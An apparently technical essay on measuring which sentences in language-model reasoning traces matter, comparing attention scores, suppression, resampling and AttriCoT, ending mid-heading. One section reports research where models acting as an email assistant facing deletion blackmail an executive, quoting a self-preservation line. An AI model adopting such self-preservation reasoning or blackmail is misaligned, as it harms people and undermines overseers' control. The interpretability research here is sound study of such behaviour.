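The share of a trace that comes after the answer is settled may depend on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal vectors partway through the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, the classifiers could predict the answer very early on MMLU, which mostly tests recall. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the model wrote. Scalena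 and colleagues found that model family made more difference than task difficulty.

Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the predicted answer shifted substantially, which suggests that such language often reflects real uncertainty. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same point as these words. A "Wait" in a trace is therefore a reason to suspect that the predicted answer shifted somewhere in the response, but not necessarily at that step.

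The scores should disagree on settled steps. Resampling gives these steps an importance near zero, so their ranking is mostly noise. Attention to them can still vary widely, because each new sentence has to attend to something, and suppressing them can still change the words the model predicts when it rechecks its work. Bogdan and colleagues' 98% cut-off avoids much of this problem.

That rule may keep sentences that the forced-answer method would count as settled. In the base-16 trace, a model forced to answer right after sentence 41 would probably output 19 bits, since it has just written that number. In the actual trace, the next 30 sentences express doubt about the result, and the correct answer is still in question at sentence 71.

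## What attention weights miss and what inflates them

Attention scores measure a different effect from suppression or resampling, and they also have flaws. A sentence's score depends partly on its position in the trace, its length and how much punctuation it contains. A sentence can also influence the answer while getting very little attention.

### Position

A sentence's position biases its receiver-head score in two directions. One bias favors earlier sentences. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so as a trace accumulates important sentences, each one can get less attention. Bogdan and colleagues give the example of a trace with two important sentences by sentence 20 and ten by sentence 100. If receiver heads split their attention evenly among them, sentence 20 gets 50% of the attention from the next few sentences and 10% from those after sentence 100. Sentence 100 never gets more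 than 10%. The two sentences could matter equally, but the earlier one would score higher.

Distance has the opposite effect. Models attend more to recent text, as in the legal cases, and late sentences are closer to the text that follows them. In a trace of 120 sentences, the sentences that count towards sentence 20's score are about 52 sentences away on average, compared with about 12 for sentence 100. Leaving out the nearest four sentences reduces late sentences' advantage but doesn't remove it.

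Bogdan and colleagues made no other correction. They acknowledge that position confounds the receiver-head results and see no reason why the two effects should cancel out. They write that exploratory analyses found no evidence that position invalidates their findings, but give no figures.

Position could also affect the causal scores. If a sentence's effect on later text fades with distance, late sentences will have larger average effects, and attention and resampling could agree simply because both favour late sentences. A partial correlation tests this by removing the part of the agreement that position can account for:

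$$\rho_{AR \cdot P} = \frac{\rho_{AR} - \rho_{AP}\,\rho_{RP}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AP}^2)(1-\rho_{RP}^2)}}$$

Here *A* is the attention score, *R* is the resampling score and *P* is the sentence's position. The published correlation between *A* and *R*, $\rho_{AR}$, is 0.22. If both scores correlated with position at 0.4, the partial correlation would be only 0.07, so position would explain most of the agreement. If attention correlated with position at 0.4 and resampling at -0.4, the partial correlation would be 0.45, so position would be masking some of the agreement.

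The formula removes only a steady rise or fall with position. Attention scores might be high at both ends of a trace and low in the middle, because early sentences share attention with fewer others and late ones are closer to the text that follows. A position-matched comparison works for any such pattern. The researcher takes pairs of sentences within, say, ten sentences of each other and counts how often the one with more attention also has the larger effect. If attention adds no information beyond position, the share should be about 50%. Bogdan and colleagues report neither test.

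*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) shows how well a simple position rule can do. The researchers had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solve GSM8K word problems, kept half the tokens of each trace, and asked the model to answer from what was left. They removed the boxed final answer from the traces, and in a second version they also deleted the last sentence and every other statement of the correct answer.

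| Tokens kept | Accuracy, boxed answer deleted | Accuracy, all statements of the answer deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the most attention | 25% | 17% |
| Random half, scattered | 39% | 12% |
| Random unbroken block | 62% | 41% |
| Last half | 75% | 39% |
| Everything | 76% | 41% |

In the first version, keeping the last half worked almost as well as keeping everything, but much of that success came from copying the answer, which the last half usually still stated. In the second version, the last half no longer beat a random block, and the high-attention tokens did slightly better than scattered random ones but much worse than any unbroken block. Scattered tokens are hard to read however a researcher picks them, so this result doesn't show that the high-attention tokens were unimportant. But researchers who find attention useful should check that it beats a rule based on position alone.

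### Attention sinks and formatting

An attention head's weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. Trained models tend to put the surplus on one token, usually the first. Researchers call this token an attention sink. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) reports that the sink receives 84% of attention on average in Llama-3.2-1B.

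The first token is normally part of the prompt, so it isn't in any of the ranked sentences. The share it takes can still change their order. Suppose two later tokens, X and Y, attend to the sink and to sentences A and B:

| Attention from | to the sink | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Sentence B ranks first, with an average of 0.16 against 0.14 for A. If the researcher drops the sink and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, X gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, while Y gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Sentence A now ranks first, with an average of 0.6 against 0.4. Tokens that send little attention to the sink count for more in the raw average, while the rescaled average counts every token equally. If X and Y had sent the same share to the sink, rescaling wouldn't have changed the order.

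Both versions are legitimate, but Papamichalis and Ruane note that researchers rarely report which one they used. In ten models, switching versions changed which of two heads was more similar to a third in 17% to 47% of comparisons.

Papamichalis and Ruane applied the same idea to sentence rankings in their study of reasoning traces. This time they set aside "scaffold" tokens (71 listed connectives plus formatting tokens) and rescaled the attention to the remaining tokens. They used 128 GSM8K problems and repeated the analysis with three random seeds. The raw and rescaled rankings put about 87% of sentence pairs in the same order (average Kendall's tau of 0.75), but the top sentence differed in 40.4% of problems.

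The study averaged attention over all heads and layers, so the figure might differ for receiver heads. It also compares the two versions of attention only with each other, so it doesn't show which is closer to a causal test. Still, a tau of 0.75 is far higher than the roughly 0.15 that corresponds to the agreement between attention and resampling. The top sentence in an attention ranking can change that often between two versions of one score, so it isn't reliable on its own. Longer lists are more stable. In a related test on individual tokens, the top 30% under the two versions had a Jaccard similarity of 0.64, meaning they shared about 78% of their tokens.

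Raw attention scores are higher for sentences in which connectives and formatting attract a lot of weight. Expressions of doubt often begin with "Wait" or "But wait", so part of their high receiver-head score may come from attention to the opening word. However, Papamichalis and Ruane estimated that the model's choice of connective carries 0.81 nats of information about the first content word that follows, more than a yes-or-no answer can carry. Leaving connectives out could therefore remove some real influence along with the noise.

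### Weight without content

A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. Suppose a head attends to a full stop with a weight of 0.8 and to the number 19 with a weight of 0.2. If their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 2), the output is:

$$0.8 \times (0.1, 0) + 0.2 \times (0, 2) = (0.08, 0.4)$$

The full stop gets four times as much attention, but nearly all of the output comes from the number. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure this with a score that combines a token's attention weight with the length and direction of its value vector:

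$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \, \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Here $o_i$ is the output and $v_j$ is the value vector as the layer adds it to the output. In the example, the full stop contributes 4% and the number 96%. A contribution is negative when the value vector points against the output.

Punctuation often behaves like the full stop in the example. In BERT, an older language model, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that full stops, commas and the special tokens that mark where a text starts or ends tended to have shorter value vectors when they received more attention. The same goes for sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes setting the first token's value vector to zero in the heads that attended to it most, which left performance about the same or slightly better.

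This inflates the scores of sentences whose punctuation draws much of the attention and lowers the relative rank of sentences whose tokens get moderate weights but have large value vectors. It could also affect which heads count as receiver heads, because a head that sends its surplus attention to a few full stops in the trace would have high kurtosis even if it retrieved almost nothing from them.

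Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether including value vectors improves the ranking of tokens. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they set the values of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. They left sinks in place because removing them does disproportionate damage. On both GSM8K and ordinary web text, raw attention was the worst of four ways to rank the tokens, and contribution weights were the best. This is convincing evidence that attention weights alone leave something out, but the test favors contribution weights because they include the vectors that the researchers set to zero. The researchers also ranked tokens in texts of at most 512 tokens, not sentences in long traces.

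Weighting attention by the lengths of the value vectors doesn't always help. *KVCompose* (2025), a paper on shrinking a model's cache, found that these lengths varied by a factor of up to about 100. It still concluded, after testing this weighting, that attention alone was a reliable way to choose which tokens to keep. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, pruned reasoning traces by repeatedly deleting the tokens whose removal least reduced the model's likelihood. Attention scores could predict the order of deletion. Raw attention weights therefore contain information about importance, even though they ignore the value vectors.

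### Relayed information

Tokens that take in information from a sentence can pass it on to later text. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that the later text can attend to those tokens but can't separate the sentence's information from everything else they contain.

Sentence 59 of the base-16 trace may be an example. It consists of the words "That seems correct", yet it gets high attention from receiver heads. The model has just redone the decimal conversion, so the vectors at those three words could hold the result of the check. If so, later tokens could get the result by attending to sentence 59 instead of the sentences where the model did the check. Nobody has tested this explanation.

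*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes such a relay in models that process images and text. When a model works through a list, it selects the next item while processing the name of a shape, then uses that choice at a later colon. A small group of attention heads carries the choice from the shape name to the colon. When the researchers blocked those heads from attending from the colon to the earlier text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of random heads in the same layers. Attention from the colon would correctly identify the token that held the choice, but not the earlier material on which the model had based it.

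Relay can also determine where attention goes, because high attention to a name can depend on information that other words hold about it. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), a model had to copy a name from earlier in the text. The researchers blocked the words around the name from attending to it, but still let the copying token attend to it directly. With two of the sentence templates, the model then attended less to the name and failed to copy it. The surrounding words needed only one or two layers of attention to pick up the information that copying relied on.

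When a sentence passes on information from an earlier one, the earlier sentence ranks lower by attention score and the sentence that relays it ranks higher. Relay within a sentence doesn't affect the ranking, because a number and the full stop after it count towards the same score. Suppressing a sentence in every layer can detect relay between sentences.

Multi-hop scores only partly solve the problem. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* describes raw attention as a mixture of useful structure and noise, and warns that it may become noisier in very long texts, such as those of 16,000 tokens or more. Following the weights over more hops also doesn't correct for the value vectors at each hop.

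### Averaging over a sentence

The receiver-head score averages attention over all the tokens in a sentence, which can hide a single decisive token. Suppose one token in a 30-token sentence, a number, gets a weight of 0.30 from later text and the other tokens get none. The sentence's average is 0.01. A four-token sentence whose tokens each get 0.02 averages 0.02, so it ranks higher even though its total weight is only 0.08.

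Averaging attention over a sentence's tokens may partly explain why calculations get low receiver-head scores. Sentence 32 of the base-16 trace is "419,424+6=419,430", and later text uses only the result. The lack of attention to the other tokens lowers the sentence's average. Short remarks such as "That seems correct" have fewer unused tokens to lower their average.

The score also averages over the tokens of the later sentence. Suppose one token in a 29-token sentence puts 0.9 of its attention on an earlier sentence that contains a required value, and the other 28 tokens put none there. The average is 0.9/29 = 0.031. The score would be higher if all 29 tokens each put just 0.04 of their attention on the earlier sentence.

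Summing a sentence's attention weights instead of averaging them favours long sentences, and taking the highest single weight makes the score sensitive to punctuation. A reasonable check is to compute all three scores and see whether the top sentences stay the same.

### Whether receiver heads carry influence

If receiver heads carry the influence of important sentences, removing them should damage the model's reasoning more than removing other heads from the same layers. The comparison uses the same layers because receiver heads are mostly in late ones, where removing any head might have a different effect than in earlier layers. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on problems that the model normally solved between 10% and 90% of the time, running it 16 times on each. Removing receiver heads was clearly more damaging only when they removed 512 heads.

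| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads (95% interval) | Accuracy without control heads (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% (39.3 to 58.3) | 52.7% (43.0 to 62.5) |
| 512 | 27.7% (17.2 to 38.2) | 37.3% (27.5 to 47.1) |

The intact model's accuracy was 64.1% (interval 56.0 to 72.1). With 512 heads removed, accuracy differed by 9.6 points. The two intervals overlap, but the difference was significant (*p* = 0.02) because the test compared accuracy on the same problems.

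The gap remained when the researchers left out attempts that hadn't produced an answer within 16,384 tokens, which they had originally counted as wrong. Among the remaining attempts, accuracy was 29% without receiver heads and 39% without the controls. The controls included some receiver heads, because in some late layers more than half of the heads were receiver heads. This overlap probably made the gap smaller.

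Removing 512 receiver heads caused a drop of 36.4 points, and removing the control heads caused a drop of 26.8, so removing heads that weren't selected for kurtosis did about three-quarters as much damage. The baseline alone has an uncertainty of about eight points either way, so a small effect from removing 128 heads, or only the 64 used for the attention score, would have been hard to detect.

A more sensitive measure might have found an effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, recommends measuring the log-probability of the correct answer, because a model can become much less confident before its answers change. Huang also found that a natural way to code the removal of one head in GPT-2 small instead removed a mixture of all the heads in its layer. The effects measured with the faulty and corrected code had a correlation of only 0.057, and the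 two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

The result can also depend on what replaces the removed head's output. Setting that output to zero gives the rest of the model an input unlike anything in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) first tried replacing it with values from reference data. Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50% whether the heads removed were linked to reasoning or found in the base model. The paper used zeroing instead, as a deliberately aggressive test.

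One possible reason it takes so many removals to see an effect is that information moves through many heads at once. In preliminary experiments for *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified copy of a model's attention layer, made up of separate features that each move one kind of information. When they limited each feature to a single head, the copy usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. Bogdan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that long traces give a damaged model many chances to correct its errors.

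*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied counting in long texts and removed heads that retrieve specific items while the model reasoned. This harmed retrieval more than removing random heads from the same layers, but again only when the number of heads removed was fairly large.

Comparisons with models that haven't had reasoning training are also inconclusive. Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B and found that the highest-scoring sentences got 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. They found no such difference for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

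An informal experiment in an online forum post tested whether removing receiver heads changes the counterfactual importance of sentences. It used one mathematics problem, 12 rollouts and two of the distilled DeepSeek models. If receiver heads carried the influence of plans, removing them should have made plans less important. Instead, the importance of plans roughly doubled, while that of calculations fell. Removing random heads also raised the importance of plans and reduced that of every other type to about zero. The sample is far too small to support a conclusion. Even if each sentence had 12 rollouts, the standard error of an answer's estimated share would be about 14 percentage points, and filtering out replacements that repeat the original would increase it.

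All of these experiments remove whole heads. A researcher could test the highest-scoring sentences themselves by leaving the heads working and blocking only their attention to those sentences. The researcher could then block the same heads' attention to other sentences at similar positions and compare the effects on the later text and the final answer.

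## Where the interventions themselves mislead

The flaws in attention scores explain only part of the weak correlation, because the interventions are also flawed. When an attention score and a causal score disagree about a sentence, the causal score may be the wrong one.

### Unfamiliar inputs

In training, a model can always attend to all earlier text, but suppression hides some of it. For example, if we hide sentence 43 of the base-16 trace, which gives the answer of 19 bits, the text still contains sentence 65, "So, why is there a difference?" The model's predictions might change because the input is strange, even if the model didn't need the hidden content. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation. They checked suppression against resampling, in which the model reads only text it could plausibly have written, but the correlation of 0.20 is weak evidence that suppression avoids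 this problem.

Deletion leaves a gap in the argument instead. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) tested whether such gaps do harm, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. It pruned the steps with the most predictable wording, either deleting them outright or leaving something in their place. At a pruning ratio of 80%, accuracy was 74% either way. At 90%, it was 68% after outright deletion and 70% when a skip marker or the words "and then" filled each gap. A different marker did no better than deletion. The paper calls signaling the omission critical, but a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence for that. A single missing sentence probably does little harm to the final answer, though it could disturb the predictions just after the cut.

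Models also seem to be poor at detecting edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that recent reasoning models detected changes with very modest accuracy, and were about as good with other models' reasoning as with their own. That makes it less likely that a model changes its behavior because it has detected the edit, but it doesn't rule out abnormal processing that the model can't report.

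Macar and colleagues found clearer evidence that interventions can mislead in their experiments with inserted sentences. In their main scenario, a model plays an email assistant that learns that its company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some traces end in blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might prevent this, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Some were off-policy, meaning that the model would probably not have written them at that point. The researchers wrote these by hand or took them from other traces. Others were on-policy, meaning that the researchers sampled them from the model at that exact position and kept those with the intended meaning.

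Off-policy sentences had effects close to zero, while on-policy sentences had larger effects and some eliminated blackmail. In slides on the work, Macar and colleagues suggest that models ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit. The table shows how often the text right after the insertion continued as if nothing had been added.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
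| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| From the same model in another context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Sampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In mathematics the pattern reversed, and the model ignored the on-policy sentences most often. Their average effect on the nearby text was still slightly larger, at 3.84 on a five-point scale compared with about 3.5 for the others. The warning about off-policy text is therefore weaker for mathematics, where the *Thought Anchors* correlations come from. These experiments also added sentences rather than suppressing or deleting them, so they can't show how much suppression or deletion distorts a ranking.

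### Redundancy and resilience

If a trace states a fact twice, hiding either copy has little effect. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted steps one at a time and found that between 0% and 8.9% were critical, depending on the model and dataset. The remaining steps could not necessarily all be deleted together. If a trace consists of ten essential facts, each stated in two steps, any one of the 20 steps can be deleted safely, but deleting both copies of a fact removes something the model needs.

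An attention score can correctly identify a step as important when an intervention misses it because the same information appears elsewhere. In the toy trace, the restatement receives high attention, and the model does use it. Suppressing it has a tiny effect only because the model can use the other copy.

The obvious remedy is to hide both copies together. JeaniceK and colleagues concluded that they would need to do this in the legal cases, where the model kept restating the evidence, but they ran out of time. A researcher who doesn't know which sentences are copies would have to test every pair. For a trace of 144 sentences, that takes 10,296 passes and about 43 million tokens, more than the 30 million estimated for resampling.

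#### Influence with no single location

Influence can also be spread so widely that no single token or sentence appears to matter. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) placed meaningless filler, such as a list of animals, between a question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, yet it often raised accuracy. When Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in code, animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers.

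The researchers copied the model's internal vectors from the animal run into the Fibonacci run. Copying them at all the filler positions in an early layer recovered over 90% of the performance difference, but copying them at just one position recovered no meaningful part of it. Someone who tested only single positions would have concluded that no position mattered.

They also blocked attention from the filler to different parts of the text while the model multiplied four-digit numbers. In this test, the filler was numbers counting up from 1, and the prompt contained no worked examples.

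| Text hidden from the filler | Accuracy without filler | With filler | With filler, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before it | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| The filler itself | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
| The system prompt | 40.2% | 48.7% | 47.9% |

No single block removed the benefit. The results without blocking range from 47.2% to 50.8%, so the changes of one to three points may be noise.

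Redundancy is only one possible explanation. The model can't use filler tokens to work on the question if they can't attend to it, so Baherwani and colleagues suggest that some of the filler's benefit comes from shifted token positions or redistributed attention. Deleting a sentence also causes both changes, so deleting even a meaningless one could have a measurable effect. Replacing the sentence with filler of the same length would be a useful control. Because the experiment tested filler rather than reasoning, it can't show how common these effects are in ordinary traces.

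Macar and colleagues found that influence was spread out in actual reasoning. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For each of 40 questions, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences of that trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the trace.

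The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. In a hypothetical trace, a rise from 20% to 70% over 50 sentences averages one percentage point per sentence, which is too small for 100 rollouts to detect. The ranking of sentences would then be mostly noise, even though the trace as a whole would determine the answer.

#### Ideas that come back

Resampling also has a problem with redundancy, because a replaced idea can return later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score. They replace the sentence and search the new continuation for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that point. The score is the number of rounds before the idea stops returning.

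In the blackmail scenario, they tested four models with 20 traces each. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," lasted only about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type. The researchers then computed a stricter importance score using only rollouts in which the idea never returned:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\,]$$

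Here $T_j$ is any sentence of the new continuation, including the replacement itself. Under ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence scored about the same. Under the stricter score, plans scored highest, while self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. An attention score that ranked plans highest in these traces would have matched the stricter score but not the ordinary one.

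The stricter score has a serious weakness, because it selects rollouts by what happens after the intervention. Suppose 60% of rollouts end in blackmail whether or not a certain planning sentence is present, so the sentence has no effect. Suppose also that all the rollouts that end in blackmail state the plan somewhere, and none of the others do. Among rollouts that never state the plan, the blackmail rate is then 0%, which makes the sentence look decisive. Some of the high score for plans may therefore come from the selection, but the low score for self-preservation is harder to explain that way.

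### Shared wording

Although redundancy hides real influence, repeated wording can make a sentence seem influential when it isn't. Language models are good at copying, so once a sentence begins "The prosecution says", an earlier sentence with the same opening makes the next words easier to predict. Deleting the earlier sentence then changes the predictions, even if the model's argument didn't depend on it.

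JeaniceK and colleagues ran into this problem when they deleted sentences from the legal traces. In the cocaine case, deleting sentence 3 notably affected sentence 19. Both contain "The prosecution says" and refer to "the threshold". They suspect that this link and several other distant ones come from induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help the model repeat what followed. Deleting sentences from the indictment also mainly affected sentences that restated the same facts.

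One of the five links that Bogdan and colleagues highlight in the base-16 trace has a similar overlap. Sentence 12 mentions a "leading zero that might affect the bit count", and in sentence 66 the model explains the discrepancy by stating that "leading zeros are not counted". The link could reflect simple copying, or sentence 12 could have supplied the idea for the explanation. Rewording sentence 12 without changing its meaning would help separate these possibilities. The other four links have no such obvious overlap.

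Shared wording could make attention scores seem a better guide to important steps than they are. When a later sentence repeats words from an earlier one, heads that attend to matching text raise the earlier sentence's attention score. Suppressing the earlier sentence also makes the repeated words harder to predict, which raises its suppression score. Both scores would then be high even if the earlier sentence contributed only its phrasing.

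### Sampling noise

Resampling scores vary by chance. A sentence's effect is the difference between two estimated accuracies, one from rollouts that keep the sentence and one from rollouts that replace it. When accuracy is near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 rollouts and 16 with ten. With 100 rollouts that keep the sentence and ten usable ones that replace it, the effect has a standard error of about 17 points. Even with 50 usable replacements, the standard error is about 9 points, so a real effect of 10 points is hard to distinguish from none.

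Noise also pushes KL scores upward, because a divergence can't be negative. If a sentence has no effect and the model chooses between *k* answers, the expected score is roughly:

$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of rollouts in the two sets. With two possible answers, and 100 rollouts in one set and 10 in the other, this is 0.055 nats. A real change in accuracy from 50% to 60% produces only 0.020 nats. A sentence with no effect and few usable replacements can therefore rank above one that matters.

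This bias should raise the scores of calculations, which tend to have fewer usable replacements than plans. Bogdan and colleagues still found that calculations scored low, so the bias can't have created the gap between calculations and plans. It could easily have changed how individual sentences ranked.

Pooling many traces reduces the noise. To study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, took one rollout from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. The largest effects they list are small. For one résumé, remarks that the question is whether to interview the applicant raised the rate of positive decisions by 7.5 points. For another, mentioning that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9. A test on a single trace would usually be too noisy to detect effects this small. However,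 the pooled result describes a kind of sentence rather than one sentence in a particular trace.

#### How noise lowers a correlation

Random error in either of two scores makes their correlation lower than it would otherwise be. The amount depends on each score's reliability, which is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. If the errors are unrelated:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_A R_R}$$

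$R_A$ is the reliability of the attention score and $R_R$ is that of the resampling score. If these were 0.7 and 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.22 would imply a true correlation of 0.22/√0.35, or about 0.37. These values are only illustrative, because Bogdan and colleagues report no reliabilities for sentence scores. The table shows how much the estimated true correlation depends on the reliabilities.

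| Reliability of attention | Reliability of resampling | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

Researchers could estimate the reliability of the resampling scores from existing data. They would split each set of 100 rollouts in half, score every sentence separately on each half, correlate the two sets of scores, and adjust the correlation for the smaller samples.

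The attention score is probably quite reliable, since averaging over many heads removes most of the differences between them. Most of the correction would therefore come from noise in resampling. Even a true correlation of 0.37 would be modest. Under the joint normal assumption used earlier, about a quarter of the sentences in the top tenth by one score would also be in the top tenth by the other, compared with 18% at a correlation of 0.22. The correction also doesn't remove errors that the two scores share, such as a bias toward late sentences.

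### AttriCoT

Wei and colleagues avoid sampling noise with AttriCoT, which estimates how each part of a recorded trace affects every later part. It splits the trace at blank lines, so the parts are usually paragraphs, and merges neighboring parts if there are more than 100. It also includes the parts of the question and the final answer.

The method deletes one unit at a time and runs the model over what remains. For each later unit *t*, it computes $L_t$, the average log-probability of the tokens that the model originally wrote there. It then fits a linear model:

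$$L_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau t} I_\tau$$

$I_\tau$ is 1 if the earlier unit $\tau$ is present and 0 if it is deleted, and $\beta_{\tau t}$ is the importance of $\tau$ for *t*. The sum includes the units of the question. When the data contain only single deletions, the equation has as many unknowns as there are distinct measurements, so it fits perfectly. Each importance score then equals the drop in average log-probability when that unit is missing.

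The linear model handles redundancy poorly because it adds up the effects of separate deletions. Suppose the average log-probability of an answer is -0.01 with two copies of a fact present, -0.02 with one and -3 with neither. Single deletions give each copy an importance of 0.01, so the model predicts -0.03 with both gone, instead of -3. An extended version, AttriCoT-2x, also deletes random pairs, one pair for every unit. A text of 100 units has 4,950 possible pairs, so this version would test any particular pair only about 2% of the time.

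#### The perturbation test

Wei and colleagues tested the rankings on four reasoning models and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each output unit, they deleted the earlier units that a method ranked highest, starting with one and going up to 20% of them, and recorded how far the log-probability fell. Plotting the drop against the share deleted gives a perturbation curve. A larger area under it means that the method found units the model depended on more. These are the areas for the GSM8K word problems:

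| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| *Thought Anchors* masking, without logs | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| *Thought Anchors* masking, with logs | 183 | 169 | 116 | 99 |
| Best result from asking a language model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Blocking attention in one layer | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

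The paper summarizes AttriCoT's advantage over *Thought Anchors* masking on GSM8K as up to 15% to 30%, but the full results range more widely, from 3% to 19% over the version of masking without logs and from 19% to 69% over the version with them. On the other datasets, the researchers compared AttriCoT only with the version without logs. AttriCoT did better by about 9% to 21% on three of them, but the two methods were almost equal on logic puzzles, where masking did slightly better for Qwen3-8B. AttriCoT-2x improved on the basic version by less than 1% on GSM8K.

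The test favors AttriCoT because it measures success the same way AttriCoT computes its scores. After one deletion, no ranking can beat AttriCoT's, since its top unit is by definition the one whose removal lowers the log-probability most. *Thought Anchors* masking measures changes in the whole distribution of possible words, which the test doesn't count. The results show that AttriCoT is good at finding what supported the recorded text, but not that its rankings would match resampling any better.

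The effect of taking logs is more worrying for the comparison with attention. It lowered the area for all four models, by 39% in Qwen3-8B, even though the deletions and divergences were otherwise the same. The correlation of 0.19 between attention and suppression might therefore also depend on whether logs are taken.

#### Blocking attention in one layer

Wei and colleagues also tested their single-layer approximation of suppression, which needs only one full pass over the text. It sends the altered layer's result through a short network to the model's output, skipping any layers in between. Its areas on GSM8K were only about 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's, and the researchers had picked the best of five layers for each model after seeing the results. Training the short network on ten problems improved the best result for only one model.

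This method intervenes on attention rather than scoring it, so its failure isn't direct evidence against receiver heads. But the failure does suggest that information about a unit reaches later text through many layers, and that intervening on only one layer misses much of the unit's influence.

#### Averages that favor late steps

Averaging a step's effects over all later text can also exaggerate the influence of late steps. In AttriCoT, a step's effects were strongest on the next few steps, then leveled off into a long, weak tail. If a step has a total effect of 1, nearly all of it on the next few steps, its average effect is 0.01 when 100 steps follow and 0.1 when ten do. Wei and colleagues attributed the steep rise in average influence near the end of many traces to this arithmetic, so they gave nearby steps more weight than distant ones.

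Bogdan and colleagues use plain averages for both suppression and resampling. Leaving out the nearest sentences removes the strongest effects, which should reduce the bias toward late sentences. But if the remaining effects still decline with distance, the averages would still favor late sentences.

### How far the interventions agree

Interventions that leave the rest of the trace unchanged seem to agree fairly well. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* describes four ways of altering a single step, including deletion, and measures how far each one moves the model's internal vectors at later steps. When one way of altering a step had a large effect, the others tended to as well. AttriCoT and *Thought Anchors* masking without logs also got similar results in the perturbation test, though different rankings can produce similar areas.

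The correlation between resampling and suppression is much weaker, at 0.20. Noise and the difference between direct and total effects both lower that figure, but the published data don't show how much each contributes.

The low agreement between suppression and resampling limits how well any other score could match both. Suppose they were equally good but imperfect measures of one underlying quantity, with unrelated errors. If they correlate at 0.20, a perfect measure would correlate with each of them at √0.20, or about 0.45. Attention's correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 are a little under half of that. The 0.20 is for pairs of sentences, so the limit for individual sentences could be higher, and attention would then fall further short of it.

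## Calibrating attention against interventions

Suppression and resampling agree so little with each other that no attention score can closely match both. Researchers can instead pick one intervention and fit an attention score to it. They run the intervention on a set of training texts, find the heads whose attention correlates with large effects, and score new texts from attention alone. The receiver-head score skips this fitting and selects heads by how peaked their attention is, whether or not that attention predicts an intervention's effects.

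### AT2

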